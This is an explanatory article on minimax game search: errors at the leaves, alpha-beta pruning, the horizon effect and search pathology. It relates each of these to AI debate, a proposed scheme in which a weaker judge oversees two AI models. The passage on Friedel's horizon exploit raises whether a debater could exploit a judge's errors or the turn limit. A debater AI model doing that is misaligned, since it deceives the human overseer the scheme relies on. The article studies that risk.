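# Minimax search as a model of AI debate: how a judge's errors travel up the argument tree

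## Minimax search to a limited depth, 1950–1975

Minimax search is a way for a computer program to choose a move in a two-player game. The program lists its own possible moves, then the opponent's possible replies, then its answers to those, and so on for a fixed number of turns. It scores every position where it stops, then works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side will pick the move that is best for it. Programs for chess, checkers and Othello have used the method for decades.

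In a game like chess, no machine can follow every line of play to the end, so the scores are estimates, and some of them will be wrong. Researchers in computer chess have long studied how a wrong score affects the choice of move as it is passed back up the tree. The same question has mattered in AI safety since 2018 because of AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI models whose work is too difficult for a person to check directly. Two models argue against each other, and a judge who knows less than either decides which has won. The judge's verdict serves as the score, and it can be wrong in the same way.

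### The tree and the evaluator

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the plan for a minimax chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Without a program to run, he specified the subroutines on paper and reasoned about how well they would play. According to Tony Marsland's 1992 survey, *Computer Chess and Search*, most early chess programs were based on that paper, and the first complete working program followed in 1958.

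Shannon began from the facts that chess involves no chance after the players draw colours and that both players know every move so far. A game theory result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that in any position, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. Chess is also *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. A single number can therefore give a position's value for both players, with White trying to raise it and Black trying to lower it.

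A *game tree* is the branching diagram of all the sequences of moves open to the two players. It starts from the position on the board. A move by one player is a *ply*, and the number of moves available at a given point is the *branching factor*. A *leaf* is a point where the search stops and the program assigns a score. The *depth* of a search, in a game program, is the number of plies between the starting position and a leaf. (Chess players count a White move and the Black reply as a single move, so a search "three moves deep" in Shannon's sense covers six plies.)

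A program that could search every branch to checkmate or a draw would play perfectly, but Shannon calculated that the search would take far too long. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a White move and a Black reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120 variations. He wrote that a machine examining one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives a figure closer to 10^106. A dictionary listing the right move for every position is also impractical, since there are around 10^43 positions.

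For a few games there is a way round this. In Nim, players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play. A machine with a rule like this needs to look only one move ahead, and Westinghouse exhibited such a machine at the New York World's Fair. Nobody has found a comparable rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that anybody would.

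So the program has to stop early and estimate. The rule that produces the estimate is the *evaluator*, or evaluation function. Shannon gave an example, written f(P) for a position P, which compares the two sides item by item:

| Item | Points for each one that White has in excess of Black |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
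| Legal move available | 0.1 |

The formula adds up White's points and subtracts Black's. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra pawn and everything else is equal, the position scores +4. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weaknesses, so each takes half a point off its owner's total. The king is worth 200 points so that checkmate outweighs everything else on the board.

The 0.5 and the 0.1 were Shannon's own rough guesses, and he thought one could probably find a counterexample to any principle of chess. The rules in the formula hold on average but may not hold in a particular position. In the 1988 article *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*, Kaindl also criticized the program for reducing everything about a position to one number with no indication of how reliable it is, a complaint that still applies to most evaluators. The rest of the program treats a score of +2 from a quiet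 endgame the same as a score of +2 from the middle of a tactical fight.

Given scores at the leaves, the *minimax rule* carries them back up. Where the program is to move, it takes the highest score among the positions it can reach. Where the opponent is to move, it takes the lowest. For a search of two plies, with P(i, j) standing for the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, White picks the move i that achieves

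max over i of [ min over j of f(P(i, j)) ].

A four-ply search alternates max, min, max, min, and deeper searches continue the pattern. The order matters because Black chooses after seeing White's move. The score this produces at the top of the tree is the tree's *minimax value*. Shannon drew a tree of three White moves with three Black replies to each. The lowest scores under the White moves were +1, −7 and −6, so White takes the move worth +1. Shannon called a strategy "type A" if it searches every variation to the same depth and then applies this rule.

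### One tree, and one wrong score

A tree of the same shape with simpler numbers shows how the rule works and how a mistake gets through it. The program has three moves, A, B and C. The opponent has three replies to each, and the evaluator scores the nine resulting positions from the program's point of view.

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
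| A | 4, 7, 9 | 4 |
| B | 3, 8, 6 | 3 |
| C | 6, 5, 2 | 2 |

The opponent will answer each move with the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth 4, B is worth 3 and C is worth 2. The program plays A, and the minimax value of the tree is 4. The 9 under A and the 8 under B don't affect the result, since a sensible opponent will never allow either.

Now suppose that the evaluator scores the 3 under B as an 8 and scores the other eight positions correctly. This wrong score at a leaf is a *leaf error*. The replies to B are now scored 8, 8 and 6, so the program gives B the lowest of these, 6, and plays it. An opponent who judges the position correctly picks the reply with the wrong score, and the program gets 3 when it could have had 4.

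If the evaluator returns x instead of 3, B's value is the smaller of x and 6. Any x above 4 changes the decision, so the exact size of the error hardly matters. Raising x above 6 doesn't increase B's value further, because the opponent would then choose the reply worth 6.

It matters much more where the error falls and whether the score is too high or too low. Raising the 8 under B to 80 changes nothing. Where the opponent chooses, a score that is too high does damage only if it hides the opponent's best reply, but a score that is too low can do damage at any leaf. If the 9 under A is misread as a 1, A's value drops to 1 and the program switches to B. Where the program chooses, the reverse is true, and overrating a single move can be enough to cause a wrong choice. Researchers began to study how such errors build up in deeper trees only in 1979.

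### The same parts in an AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, defined debate as a game with similar rules. Two AI models, the debaters, receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. In terms of a chess program, the transcript so far corresponds to the position on the board, a statement to a move, the turn limit to the depth of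 the search, and the judge's verdict to the score at a leaf. The judge is therefore the evaluator, and a mistaken verdict is a leaf error. However, a debate follows a single line of argument, while a chess program scores a great many lines before it moves.

### Alpha-beta pruning

A program that literally applies the minimax rule scores every leaf, but it doesn't need to. In the tree above, once the program has calculated that A is worth 4, it can reject another move by showing that it is worse, without finding its exact value. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*, and several people invented it independently from the 1950s on. "Alpha" is the lowest score the program can already guarantee itself, and "beta" is the highest score the opponent can already limit it to. The procedure runs as follows on the tree of nine leaves with the correct scores.

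1. The program scores all three replies to A and gets 4, 7 and 9. A is worth 4, so alpha is now 4.
2. It turns to B and scores the first reply, which comes to 3. The opponent can therefore hold B to 3 or less. That is already below 4, so B is out. The program never scores the 8 and the 6.
3. It turns to C. The first reply scores 6, which leaves C in the running, and so does the second, at 5. The third scores 2, and C is out as well.

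The program has scored seven leaves and skipped two. With a luckier order of replies, it would have looked at the 2 under C first, dropped C at once and finished after five leaves.

A two-ply search uses only alpha. From the third ply on, the search also uses beta to account for the opponent's alternatives. Suppose the search has already found a reply for the opponent that holds the program to 5. If it then examines a different reply and finds a continuation worth 7 to the program, it can stop examining that reply, because the opponent has a better one and will not choose it. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha-Beta* explains more generally that one refutation is enough to reject a move, so looking for a stronger one is wasted effort.

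How much can this save? Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published the standard analysis in 1975. They took a uniform tree, with the same branching factor b at every point and the same depth d along every line. As Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, recount, Knuth and Moore proved a lower bound on the leaves that any search of such a tree to fixed depth has to examine. The bound is

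b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈d/2⌉ is half the depth rounded up and ⌊d/2⌋ is half the depth rounded down. The count itself is older. Edwards and Hart (1963), in *Alpha Beta Heuristic*, a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, credit it to a theorem by Michael Levin about the best case for alpha-beta, and check it on a tree with three branches at every point and four plies, where 17 of the 81 leaves suffice.

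The formula counts the leaves a search needs to prove both that the program can get at least the minimax value and that it can get no more. To prove the first, the search can fix one good move at each of the program's turns and check every reply at each of the opponent's. The opponent has ⌊d/2⌋ turns, which gives b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. To prove the second, the search can fix one good reply at each of the opponent's turns and check every move at each of the program's, which gives b^⌈d/2⌉ leaves. The formula subtracts 1 because exactly one leaf belongs to both sets, the one reached when both sides play their best. In the small tree, the leaves 4, 7 and 9 under A prove that the program can get at least 4, and the leaves 4, 3 and 2, one under each move, prove that it can get no more. The two sets share the leaf 4, so there are 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 different leaves.

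For chess, with Shannon's figure of 30 moves per position, the numbers come out like this.

| Depth in plies | Leaves in the full tree | Fewest leaves a search can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 929 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 5 | 24,300,000 | 27,899 |
| 6 | 729,000,000 | 53,999 |

At six plies, perfect pruning reduces the number of leaves by a factor of 13,500. Shannon had rounded the six-ply tree up to 10^9 leaves and calculated that a machine scoring one position per microsecond would need more than 16 minutes for each move, or about ten hours for its half of a 40-move game. With perfect pruning, the same machine would need about a twentieth of a second per move. At even depths in the table, the best-case count is close to twice the square root of the full count, so a program that prunes well can search about twice as deep in the same time.

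How well a program prunes depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If it always tries the worst move first, it skips nothing and scores the full tree. A perfect order would require already knowing the best moves, which would make the search unnecessary. Real programs still get close, mostly by searching to a shallow depth first and using the results to order the moves for the next, deeper search. Plaat and colleagues measured three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. When a cut-off occurred well above the leaves, the first move tried produced it more than 90% of the time. Earlier authors had reported chess programs within a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 of the minimum.

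The uniform tree is a simplification. Branching factors vary within a game, and different orders of moves often lead to the same position, which a program can store and look up instead of searching again. For chess at nine plies, recognising such repeats shrank the smallest possible tree by a factor of about 4. Plaat and his co-authors concluded that Knuth and Moore's count is a poor guide to how many leaves a real program needs, though it still gives a fair indication of the scale of the saving from pruning.

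As Kaindl notes, alpha-beta pruning guarantees the same minimax value and the same choice of move as a search of the whole tree, so it preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. In the earlier example, the evaluator scores the 3 under B as an 8. The pruning program still gets 4 for A. It then scores all three replies to B, finds 8, 8 and 6, and raises alpha to 6. The first reply to C scores 6, so C cannot beat B, and the program drops C and plays B. The evaluator's error changes which leaves the program skips, but the program makes the same mistake as a full search.

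It might seem that pruning ought to remove some errors, since a program cannot misjudge a position that it never scores. But the leaves that it skips are those that could not have affected the result. Once the first reply to B has scored 3, the two remaining replies could have any scores at all and the program would still reject B, a point that Edwards and Hart make about their own example. A full search would have scored those leaves, perhaps wrongly, and then ignored them. Pruning therefore neither adds leaf error nor takes any away. What it gives the programmer is speed, which in practice means depth. (In a debate, which follows only one line, the debaters decide what to leave out.)

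### The horizon effect

Searching to a fixed depth also causes errors that depend more on where the search stops than on how finely the evaluator is tuned. Shannon had already noticed the simplest case. White captures Black's queen with its own queen, and Black is about to recapture. A search that stops between the two captures counts White as a queen ahead, worth 9 points in Shannon's formula, when in fact the players are trading queens and neither is ahead.

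Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who had turned to computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that the trouble went much further. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973), he named it the *horizon effect*, in which the program misjudges a position because the decisive event lies just beyond the depth at which the search stops. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), contains the example that people still use. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the moves in modern notation, where a capital letter stands for a piece (B for bishop, R for rook, N for knight), a pawn move has no letter, and x marks a capture.

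The program is playing White and has a bishop on a4, which a black pawn is attacking. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black pushes another pawn to c4 and the bishop has no escape. A human player can tell at a glance that the bishop is lost. The sensible course is to accept the loss and get as much for the bishop as possible.

The program searches three plies: a White move, a Black reply and a White move. At each leaf, it checks whether any series of captures would change the material. It tries the retreat, 1.Bb3, and after 1...c4 and any third ply, the check on captures finds that Black wins the bishop, so the retreat gets a bad score. The program then tries 1.e5, a pawn move that attacks a black knight. If Black ignores the threat and takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the material is level. Black does better to take the pawn, 1...dxe5, and White continues 2.Bb3. The search reaches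 its three-ply limit here, and Black has no capture that wins the bishop. Black can still trap the bishop by pushing the pawn to c4, but the search misses this because the push comes on the fourth ply and is not a capture.

The program therefore scores the leaf after 2.Bb3 as one pawn down. A pawn is worth 1 and a bishop about 3, so 1.e5 scores better than losing the bishop, and the program plays it. After Black takes the pawn, the program searches three plies from the new position, and the search again includes the push to c4 and the loss of the bishop. The program then finds another delay, 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop and pushes the loss of its own bishop beyond the search depth once more. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from a position in which they were well ahead to one that was hopeless.

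In terms of the nine-leaf tree, the position after 2.Bb3 is a leaf that the evaluator has overrated by about a bishop. The program reached that leaf because it looks for the line with the best backed-up score. When every accurately scored line loses a bishop, the best score belongs to a line where the evaluator's score leaves out the loss. The better the program is at finding moves that delay the loss, the more reliably it chooses such a line. Berliner wrote that for the program "reality exists in terms of the output of the static evaluation function."

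Friedel, a journalist who wrote about chess computers in the 1980s, gives an example in which the delays turn a win into a draw. Black is winning easily and only has to give up a rook that White's bishop is attacking; a modern program finds a forced mate in 14 moves. Many programs of the time tried to keep the rook by putting four pawns in the bishop's path, one after another, with 1...f6 2.Bxf6 e5 3.Bxe5 d4 4.Bxd4 c3 5.Bxc3. Without those pawns, Black can no longer win.

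An opponent who knows where the horizon lies can also exploit it. In another of Friedel's positions, from 1983, White can capture a knight in the corner but then loses to Black's advancing pawns. Playing White against a commercial chess computer, Friedel instead moved his king to a square from which it could return to take the knight later. This brought the capture inside the computer's search, and the computer sacrificed two pawns, one after the other, to push it back out. By the time White took the knight, Black could no longer win. Friedel remarks that the nonsensical king move was White's only chance of a draw. He had noticed a pattern in the evaluator's mistakes and chose his moves to cause them. Whether a debater can exploit a turn limit or a judge in the same way is a question for the later research on debate.

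Berliner called the bishop example the *negative* horizon effect, because the program is putting off a loss. He thought people had largely overlooked a *positive* form, in which the program rushes to secure a gain. In one of his examples, White wants to put a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away on the next move. A five-ply search still "achieves" the goal. White exchanges a pair of pawns and then a pair of rooks, which uses up four plies, and puts the knight on the square with the fifth. The search stops there, so it never considers Black's reply. White cannot take back the exchanges once they have been played.

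In a second example, the gain is real but the program takes it too soon. Berliner shows that White's pawn will certainly become a queen if White first makes two quiet moves to prepare. That larger gain lies beyond the horizon of a three-ply search, so the program pushes the pawn at once and wins only a knight in exchange for it.

### Quiescence search and its limits

Shannon proposed a remedy in the same paper that described the problem. Counting material makes sense only in a *quiescent* position, one where no exchange is under way. He defined a test, g(P), which equals 1 if a piece is attacked by a piece of lower value or by more pieces than defend it, or if the opponent has a check available, and 0 otherwise. The program would follow each variation until g(P) was 0, going at least two moves deep and at most about ten. A further rule would select which moves to explore, giving priority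 to checks and captures. He called a program with both improvements "type B". He had human players in mind. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered 44 positions in all when choosing a move, while Shannon's six-ply search would consider about 10^9.

*Quiescence search*, as programmers came to use it, is a simpler version of this. When the main search reaches its limit, the program tries the captures before scoring the position, then the captures that answer those, and so on until none are worth making. At each step, the side to move may accept the position as it stands instead of capturing. The program then uses the minimax rule to carry the result back to the leaf. In the exchange of queens, the program looks one ply further, finds the recapture, and scores the position as level. This removes the crudest errors, and Kaindl reports that most programs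 handle simple cases of this sort without difficulty.

Quiescence search is practical because it follows only captures. Following every move until the board went quiet would amount to a second full search with no depth limit. But the restriction also causes the search's failures, because many threats in chess do not begin with a capture. The program in Berliner's bishop example ran a quiescence search and still missed the loss, because a pawn traps the bishop by stepping forward and only afterwards takes it. Kaindl gives another example, in which a pawn move attacks two rooks at once. Black usually cannot save both, but no capture has taken place yet, so a program that lets Black decline to capture will not detect the threat. Assuming that one of the rooks is lost does not work either, since a rook that can move away with check may get Black out of trouble.

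Berliner blamed the use of two searches with different rules of admission. The main search considers every move, while the quiescence search considers almost none. A program can change the order of events so that a problem moves out of the main search, which would detect it, and into the quiescence search, which will not. Richard Greenblatt, whose program of 1967 was the first to attract wide attention, had found a partial cure. Whenever the search settled on a new best line, his program extended that line by another two plies to see whether the advantage lasted. In the bishop example, the extension reveals the push to c4, and the program keeps its pawn. But two more plies can expose only a threat that takes one move to carry out. Berliner thought that people had not noticed this limit because the programs of the day were too poor for two-move threats to be their main problem. In his view,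 moving the horizon further away could not solve the problem.

Berliner proposed removing the difference between the two searches by letting each line run until it came to a natural end, with no depth set in advance. This is feasible only if the program considers very few moves at each point, so it needs much more chess knowledge. His program, CAPS-II, considered between 1.5 and 3 moves per position on average and regularly reached ten plies, when the best programs of the time managed about five. It solved tactical problems that they could not. But it also failed on some problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved, and Berliner acknowledged that it did not play a good complete game. He said this was partly because it had little of the knowledge needed to judge a position once the tactics were over.

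The positive horizon effect is even harder to fix by extending captures. When a program wins a pawn too early, its search has made no mistake within the depth it covered, and Berliner did not think the search could fairly be blamed. Avoiding this error requires knowing that a better version of the same gain may be available, and no rule for extending captures supplies that knowledge of chess. Long after Berliner's thesis, Marsland still listed delaying moves as an unresolved defect of chess programs, in a passage from his 1992 survey reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki.

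## The finding that deeper search can multiply errors, 1979–1983

Pruning let chess programs search deeper, and the programs that searched deeper generally won. Until about 1979, almost everyone who worked on them assumed that looking further ahead leads to better moves, even when the scores at the leaves are unreliable. The evidence for this came entirely from games the programs had played. Two researchers independently tried to calculate the benefit of extra depth and found that, in simple models, searching deeper makes the choice of move worse.

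Dana Nau and Donald Beal each found that deeper minimax search can lead to worse decisions, an effect called *search pathology*. Nau reported the result in his 1979 doctoral thesis at Duke University, and Beal, a lecturer at the University of London, published his paper in 1980. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology* page credits Beal with the discovery and Nau with the name, though Nau's thesis came first. Beal calculated how reliable the minimax value at the top of the tree is, while Nau calculated how often the program picks a correct move.

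### Beal's model

Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reprints the 1980 analysis with light edits. He wanted to know how much more reliable a backed-up value is than the evaluator's own score for the same position. He analyzed a simplified game in which every position has the same number of moves, b, and is truly either a win or a loss for the player to move. The evaluator returns "win" or "loss", and it is wrong with a small probability that doesn't depend on the position or on its other mistakes.

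He also needed the share of winning positions to stay the same at every depth. A position is a loss only if all b moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If a share w of the positions at one level are wins for the player to move, the share of losses one level up is w^b. Beal kept w constant across levels by solving 1 − w = w^b. For b = 2, about 61.8% of positions are wins for the player to move and 38.2% are losses.

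Beal expected to find that backing up reduces the chance of error. He found that it increases it a little with every ply.

### Following an error up the tree

The evaluator can make two kinds of error at a leaf. It scores a true win for the player to move as a loss with probability α, and a true loss as a win with probability β. (These are unrelated to the alpha and beta of pruning.) A position one ply above the leaves has b moves, each leading to a leaf where the opponent is to move.

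Suppose first that the position is truly lost. Then the opponent wins at every one of the b leaves, and the program gets the position right only if it reads all of them correctly. The chance of that is (1 − α)^b, so the new chance of mistaking a loss for a win is

β' = 1 − (1 − α)^b.

A single misread leaf is enough to make the program score a move as winning and play it. Likewise, in the nine-leaf tree, overrating one move could mislead the side choosing.

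Suppose instead that the position is truly won. At least one move then leads to a leaf that the opponent loses. The program misses the win only if it misreads every such leaf and also reads every other leaf correctly. (If it misread one of the others as lost for the opponent, it would score the position as a win after all, for the wrong reason.) With j winning moves the chance is β^j (1 − α)^(b−j). The new α' is the average of this over all the values of j from 1 to b, weighted by how often a won position has exactly j winning moves. With w for the share of wins, as before, that comes to

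α' = Σ C(b, j) (1 − w)^j w^(b−j) β^j (1 − α)^(b−j) / (1 − w^b),

where C(b, j) is the number of ways to choose j moves out of b. Beal worked with an approximation that ignores the chance of two errors among the same set of replies. Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, derives the recursion without that shortcut.

For b = 2 the formula is short. About 76.4% of won positions have one winning move and 23.6% have two, which gives

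α' = 0.764 β(1 − α) + 0.236 β².

The figures below are this report's own calculations from the two formulas, with b = 2, a constant win rate of 0.618, and a 5% rate for each kind of leaf error.

| Plies backed up | True wins scored as losses (α) | True losses scored as wins (β) | All positions scored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
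| 3 | 5.2% | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 20.4% | 12.3% |
| 6 | 15.5% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 21.7% | 26.6% |

After one ply, α falls from 5% to 3.7%, because a won position is scored correctly if the evaluator recognises any one winning move, or even if it mistakes a losing move for a winning one. But β nearly doubles, because the evaluator can mistake either of the two moves from a lost position for a win. On the next ply the players swap roles, so the larger error feeds into α. The overall error rate rises with each ply, and after six it is about three times the rate at the leaves.

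When errors are very small, the formulas reduce to β' ≈ 2α and α' ≈ 0.764β. Two plies therefore multiply each kind of error by about 1.53, or 1.24 per ply. When errors start at 5%, growth is slightly slower, about 1.20 per ply over the first six plies, because some errors begin to cancel. Beal's approximation also gives 1.24. His general formula for the growth per ply is b(1 − w)/w, and this growth increases with the number of moves per position.

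| Branching factor | Growth in error per ply |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 40 | 2.82 |

With Shannon's figure of 30 moves for a chess position, the formula has the error rate growing by a factor of about 2.6 per ply, or roughly 330 over six plies. If chess behaved like this, a six-ply search could be 99% reliable only with an evaluator that misjudged fewer than one leaf in 30,000. Chess evaluators were far less accurate than that, yet six-ply programs still beat five-ply programs. Beal took this as a sign that his model had left out some essential property of real games.

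### Nau's theorem

A program can play well with incorrect values as long as it scores the better move above the worse one, and it may still do so if every score is wrong in the same direction. Beal listed this among the possible explanations for his result. Nau's analysis rules out this explanation, at least for the trees he studied, because it deals directly with the choice of move.

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) defined a family of infinite trees, G(m,n), in which every position has m + n moves. If the player to move is winning, m of those moves keep the win and n lose it, and if the player to move is losing, every move loses. The choice therefore matters only in won positions, where a program that picks at random keeps the win with probability m/(m+n).

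The evaluator in this model returns a whole number from 0 to some maximum r. A perfect evaluator would give r to every position that a given player wins and 0 to every position that player loses. Nau assumed that the actual scores differ from these ideals by amounts that are independent across positions and have the same distribution for wins and losses. An evaluator that fits these assumptions can be nearly perfect or very poor.

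Nau proved that for almost every evaluator of this kind, and for all but finitely many pairs m and n, the chance that a search of depth d picks a correct move tends to m/(m+n) as d grows. The deeper the program searches, the closer it comes to choosing at random. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so an evaluator drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of being one. Nau plotted the chance of a correct move for five evaluators on G(1,1), where random choice is right half the time, and all five curves approached 0.5 as the depth increased.

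Unlike a real game, an infinite tree has no final positions. But G(m,n) can be cut off at a chosen depth to make a finite game, and the decline then continues until the search reaches the end. At that point the program uses the true results and plays perfectly.

### Why the choice becomes random

Nau's explanation is that sibling moves, the alternatives open to a player at one position, end up with equal backed-up values, so the program has to choose among them at random.

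Beal's tree shows this happening (the numbers are again this reference's own calculation). Let s be the share of positions that the search scores as wins for the player to move. The search scores a position as a loss when it scores every reply as a win for the opponent, so the share one level up is 1 − s^b. For b = 2, a share of 0.618 stays the same from one level to the next. Any other share moves further from 0.618 with each ply, alternating above and below it.

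The true share of wins is 61.8% at every level of the tree. An evaluator with 5% error of each kind scores 60.6% of the leaves as wins. After backing up ten plies, the share scored as wins is 51.8%. After 20 plies it is 4.1%, and after 21 it is 99.8%. At these depths, almost every position at a given level has the same score, whoever is winning, so comparing two of them gives a program almost no information.

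Suppose a program must choose between one winning and one losing move, scores each as a win or a loss, and breaks ties with a coin toss. Its chance of choosing correctly is 1 − (α + β)/2. In the table above, a one-ply search, which compares the leaves directly, is right 95% of the time, while a seven-ply search, which compares values passed up through six plies, is right 85% of the time. As the search gets deeper, α + β approaches 1 and the chance of choosing correctly approaches 50%.

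### The board-splitting game

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, used a game that two people could play and an evaluator that any programmer might write for it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had invented the game to study the efficiency of search methods, not pathology. Nau's choices answered two possible objections to his earlier work: that nobody plays G(m,n), and that he had simply assumed an evaluator with random errors.

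The board is a grid of squares, each holding a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player cuts what remains in half horizontally and throws one half away. They continue until one square is left. Whoever moved last wins if it holds a 1 and loses if it holds a 0. A game of ten moves starts with 1,024 squares.

In a long game, the player with the last move almost always has a forced win if the proportion of 1s is above a critical value, and almost never has one if it is below. For two-way cuts the critical value is 0.382, which is also the share of lost positions in Beal's model and comes from the same equation. Nau set the probability of a 1 to this value so that both players would have a reasonable chance of winning.

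The evaluator counts the 1s. More 1s should be better for the last player, which Nau notes can be proved by induction. The count is also very accurate near the end of the game. With two moves left there are four squares, and the last player wins if each of the two columns contains a 1. Three or four 1s therefore guarantee a win, one or none guarantees a loss, and two can mean either. Given a won board and a lost board of this size, a program that compares their counts tells them apart correctly 94.7% of the time.

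Nau calculated the chance of choosing the winning move in positions where one move wins and the other loses. The results below are for positions with ten moves left.

| Depth of search in plies | Chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 66.6% |
| 3 | 66.3% |
| 4 | 65.8% |
| 5 | 65.8% |
| 6 | 65.0% |
| 7 | 65.6% |
| 8 | 58.1% |
| 9 | 100% |

An eight-ply search from here scores boards with two moves left. Comparing these boards directly gives the right answer 94.7% of the time, but after minimax carries their scores to the top, the program is right only 58.1% of the time. That is not much better than chance and worse than a one-ply search. At nine plies, the count of 1s always identifies the winner, so the search makes no errors. A simulation of 3,200 games for each game length gave figures within 4% of the calculated ones.

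This result is harder to dismiss than the theorem. People had suggested to Nau that deeper search helps in chess because evaluators become more accurate near the end of the game. In the board-splitting game, the evaluator does become much more accurate near the end, but pathology still appears.

The pathology does not appear in every version of the game. With two-way cuts and seven moves or fewer to play, deeper search tends to help. But Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, found that short games also become pathological if each cut divides the board into more pieces. With seven moves left, searching five plies deep instead of one raised the rate of correct choices from 76.2% to 81.1% with two-way cuts, but lowered it from 59.4% to 53.8% with five-way cuts.

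The 1983 paper has a related theorem. Suppose that at every position the evaluator has at least some fixed chance of returning its highest possible score, whatever it returns for other positions at the same depth. If that chance exceeds the tree's critical value, the probability that all the moves tie tends to 1 as the search deepens. The critical value is 38% for two moves per position, 16% for ten and 6% for 50, and it falls towards zero as the number of moves grows. Any evaluator with such a minimum chance will therefore produce pathology once the branching factor is large enough. The board-splitting game does not quite fit, since an evaluator that counts 1s can never give its top score to a lost position, so pathology evidently extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

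### Pearl's condition

Pearl calculated how fast an evaluator must improve to keep pace with the growth in error, for a certain class of games and a wide range of evaluators. According to Nau, Pearl found that the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each extra level of search for the program to avoid pathology.

In Nau's figures for one-ply search, a program that chooses between two boards by counting 1s is wrong 32.5% of the time with ten moves left and 29.9% with nine, a reduction of about 8%. The error falls faster later, but even between four moves left and three it drops by only 46%, from 9.8% to 5.3%. By this rough measure, the evaluator falls short of Pearl's condition until the very last moves, which fits the decline Nau observed.

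The threshold varies with the number of moves per position. In Beal's model with two moves, small errors grow by a factor of 1.24 per ply, so an evaluator that made 19% fewer errors at each extra ply would break even. The break-even reduction is 49% with ten moves and 62% with 30. Pearl's "more than half" is best read as an indication of how demanding the requirement is. In a passage that Kaindl quotes, Pearl concluded from the analysis that error amplification by minimax is "an established fact" and that ordinary games merely mask it.

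### Other ways of combining the scores

The evaluator supplies the errors, but the minimax rule is what makes them grow. It treats each score as if it were certainly true and discards all but the highest or lowest. Pearl proposed to treat the scores as probabilities instead. If x₁ to x_b are the chances that the opponent wins after each of the b replies, and these chances are independent, then the player to move wins with probability

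1 − x₁x₂…x_b.

Here every reply contributes to the result. A position with three promising moves gets a higher value than a position with one, whereas minimax would give them the same value if their best moves had equal scores.

Nau tried this product rule on the board-splitting game and the pathology went away. With ten moves left, the chance of a correct choice rose from 67.0% at one ply to 74.7% at eight, compared with 58.1% for minimax at eight. Both methods used the same leaves and evaluator.

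The advantage in actual play was disappointingly small. Nau set the two rules against each other in 3,200 games at each depth. When both players counted 1s, the product rule did best at six plies, winning 54.0% of the games, but it won only 47.8% at three plies. With a second evaluator, which Pearl had suggested as a closer estimate of the chance of a forced win, the product rule's best result was 54.9%, again at six plies. Winning takes a series of good decisions, and for much of the game the two rules choose about equally well. The product rule also prevents alpha-beta pruning, because every reply affects the product, and for most purposes losing the extra depth that pruning allows is a serious drawback.

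Beal proposed a different approach, which he called consistency search. Under his assumptions, a position's own score and the value backed up from one ply below it are independent estimates. If each is wrong with probability p, both are wrong with probability p², so a 5% error becomes 0.25% where the two agree. Beal's program would stop searching at positions where they agreed and continue where they didn't. He pointed out that chess programs already did something similar in their quiescence searches. Deeper search does help in this scheme, but only because the program uses the scores to choose which positions to search further.

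### What the models assume

Nobody had seen pathology in chess or checkers, so the obvious explanation was that it came from the assumptions in the analyses. Beal offered six possible explanations for his result, most of them doubts about his own model. The analyses share four main simplifications, with one partial exception.

- Errors at different leaves are independent. If the evaluator misjudges one position, it is no more likely to misjudge the position next to it. In the board-splitting game the squares are independent, so the true values and the scores of sibling positions are independent as well. Kaindl concluded from the work of the following years that independence, either of the true values or of the errors, is a necessary condition for pathology. (Whether it holds for a judge in an AI debate is a separate question, with a calculation of its own.)
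- Every line of play has the same length. No game ends early, and the search stops at the same depth everywhere. Abramson (1986), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, singled out this assumption as one that most real games violate.
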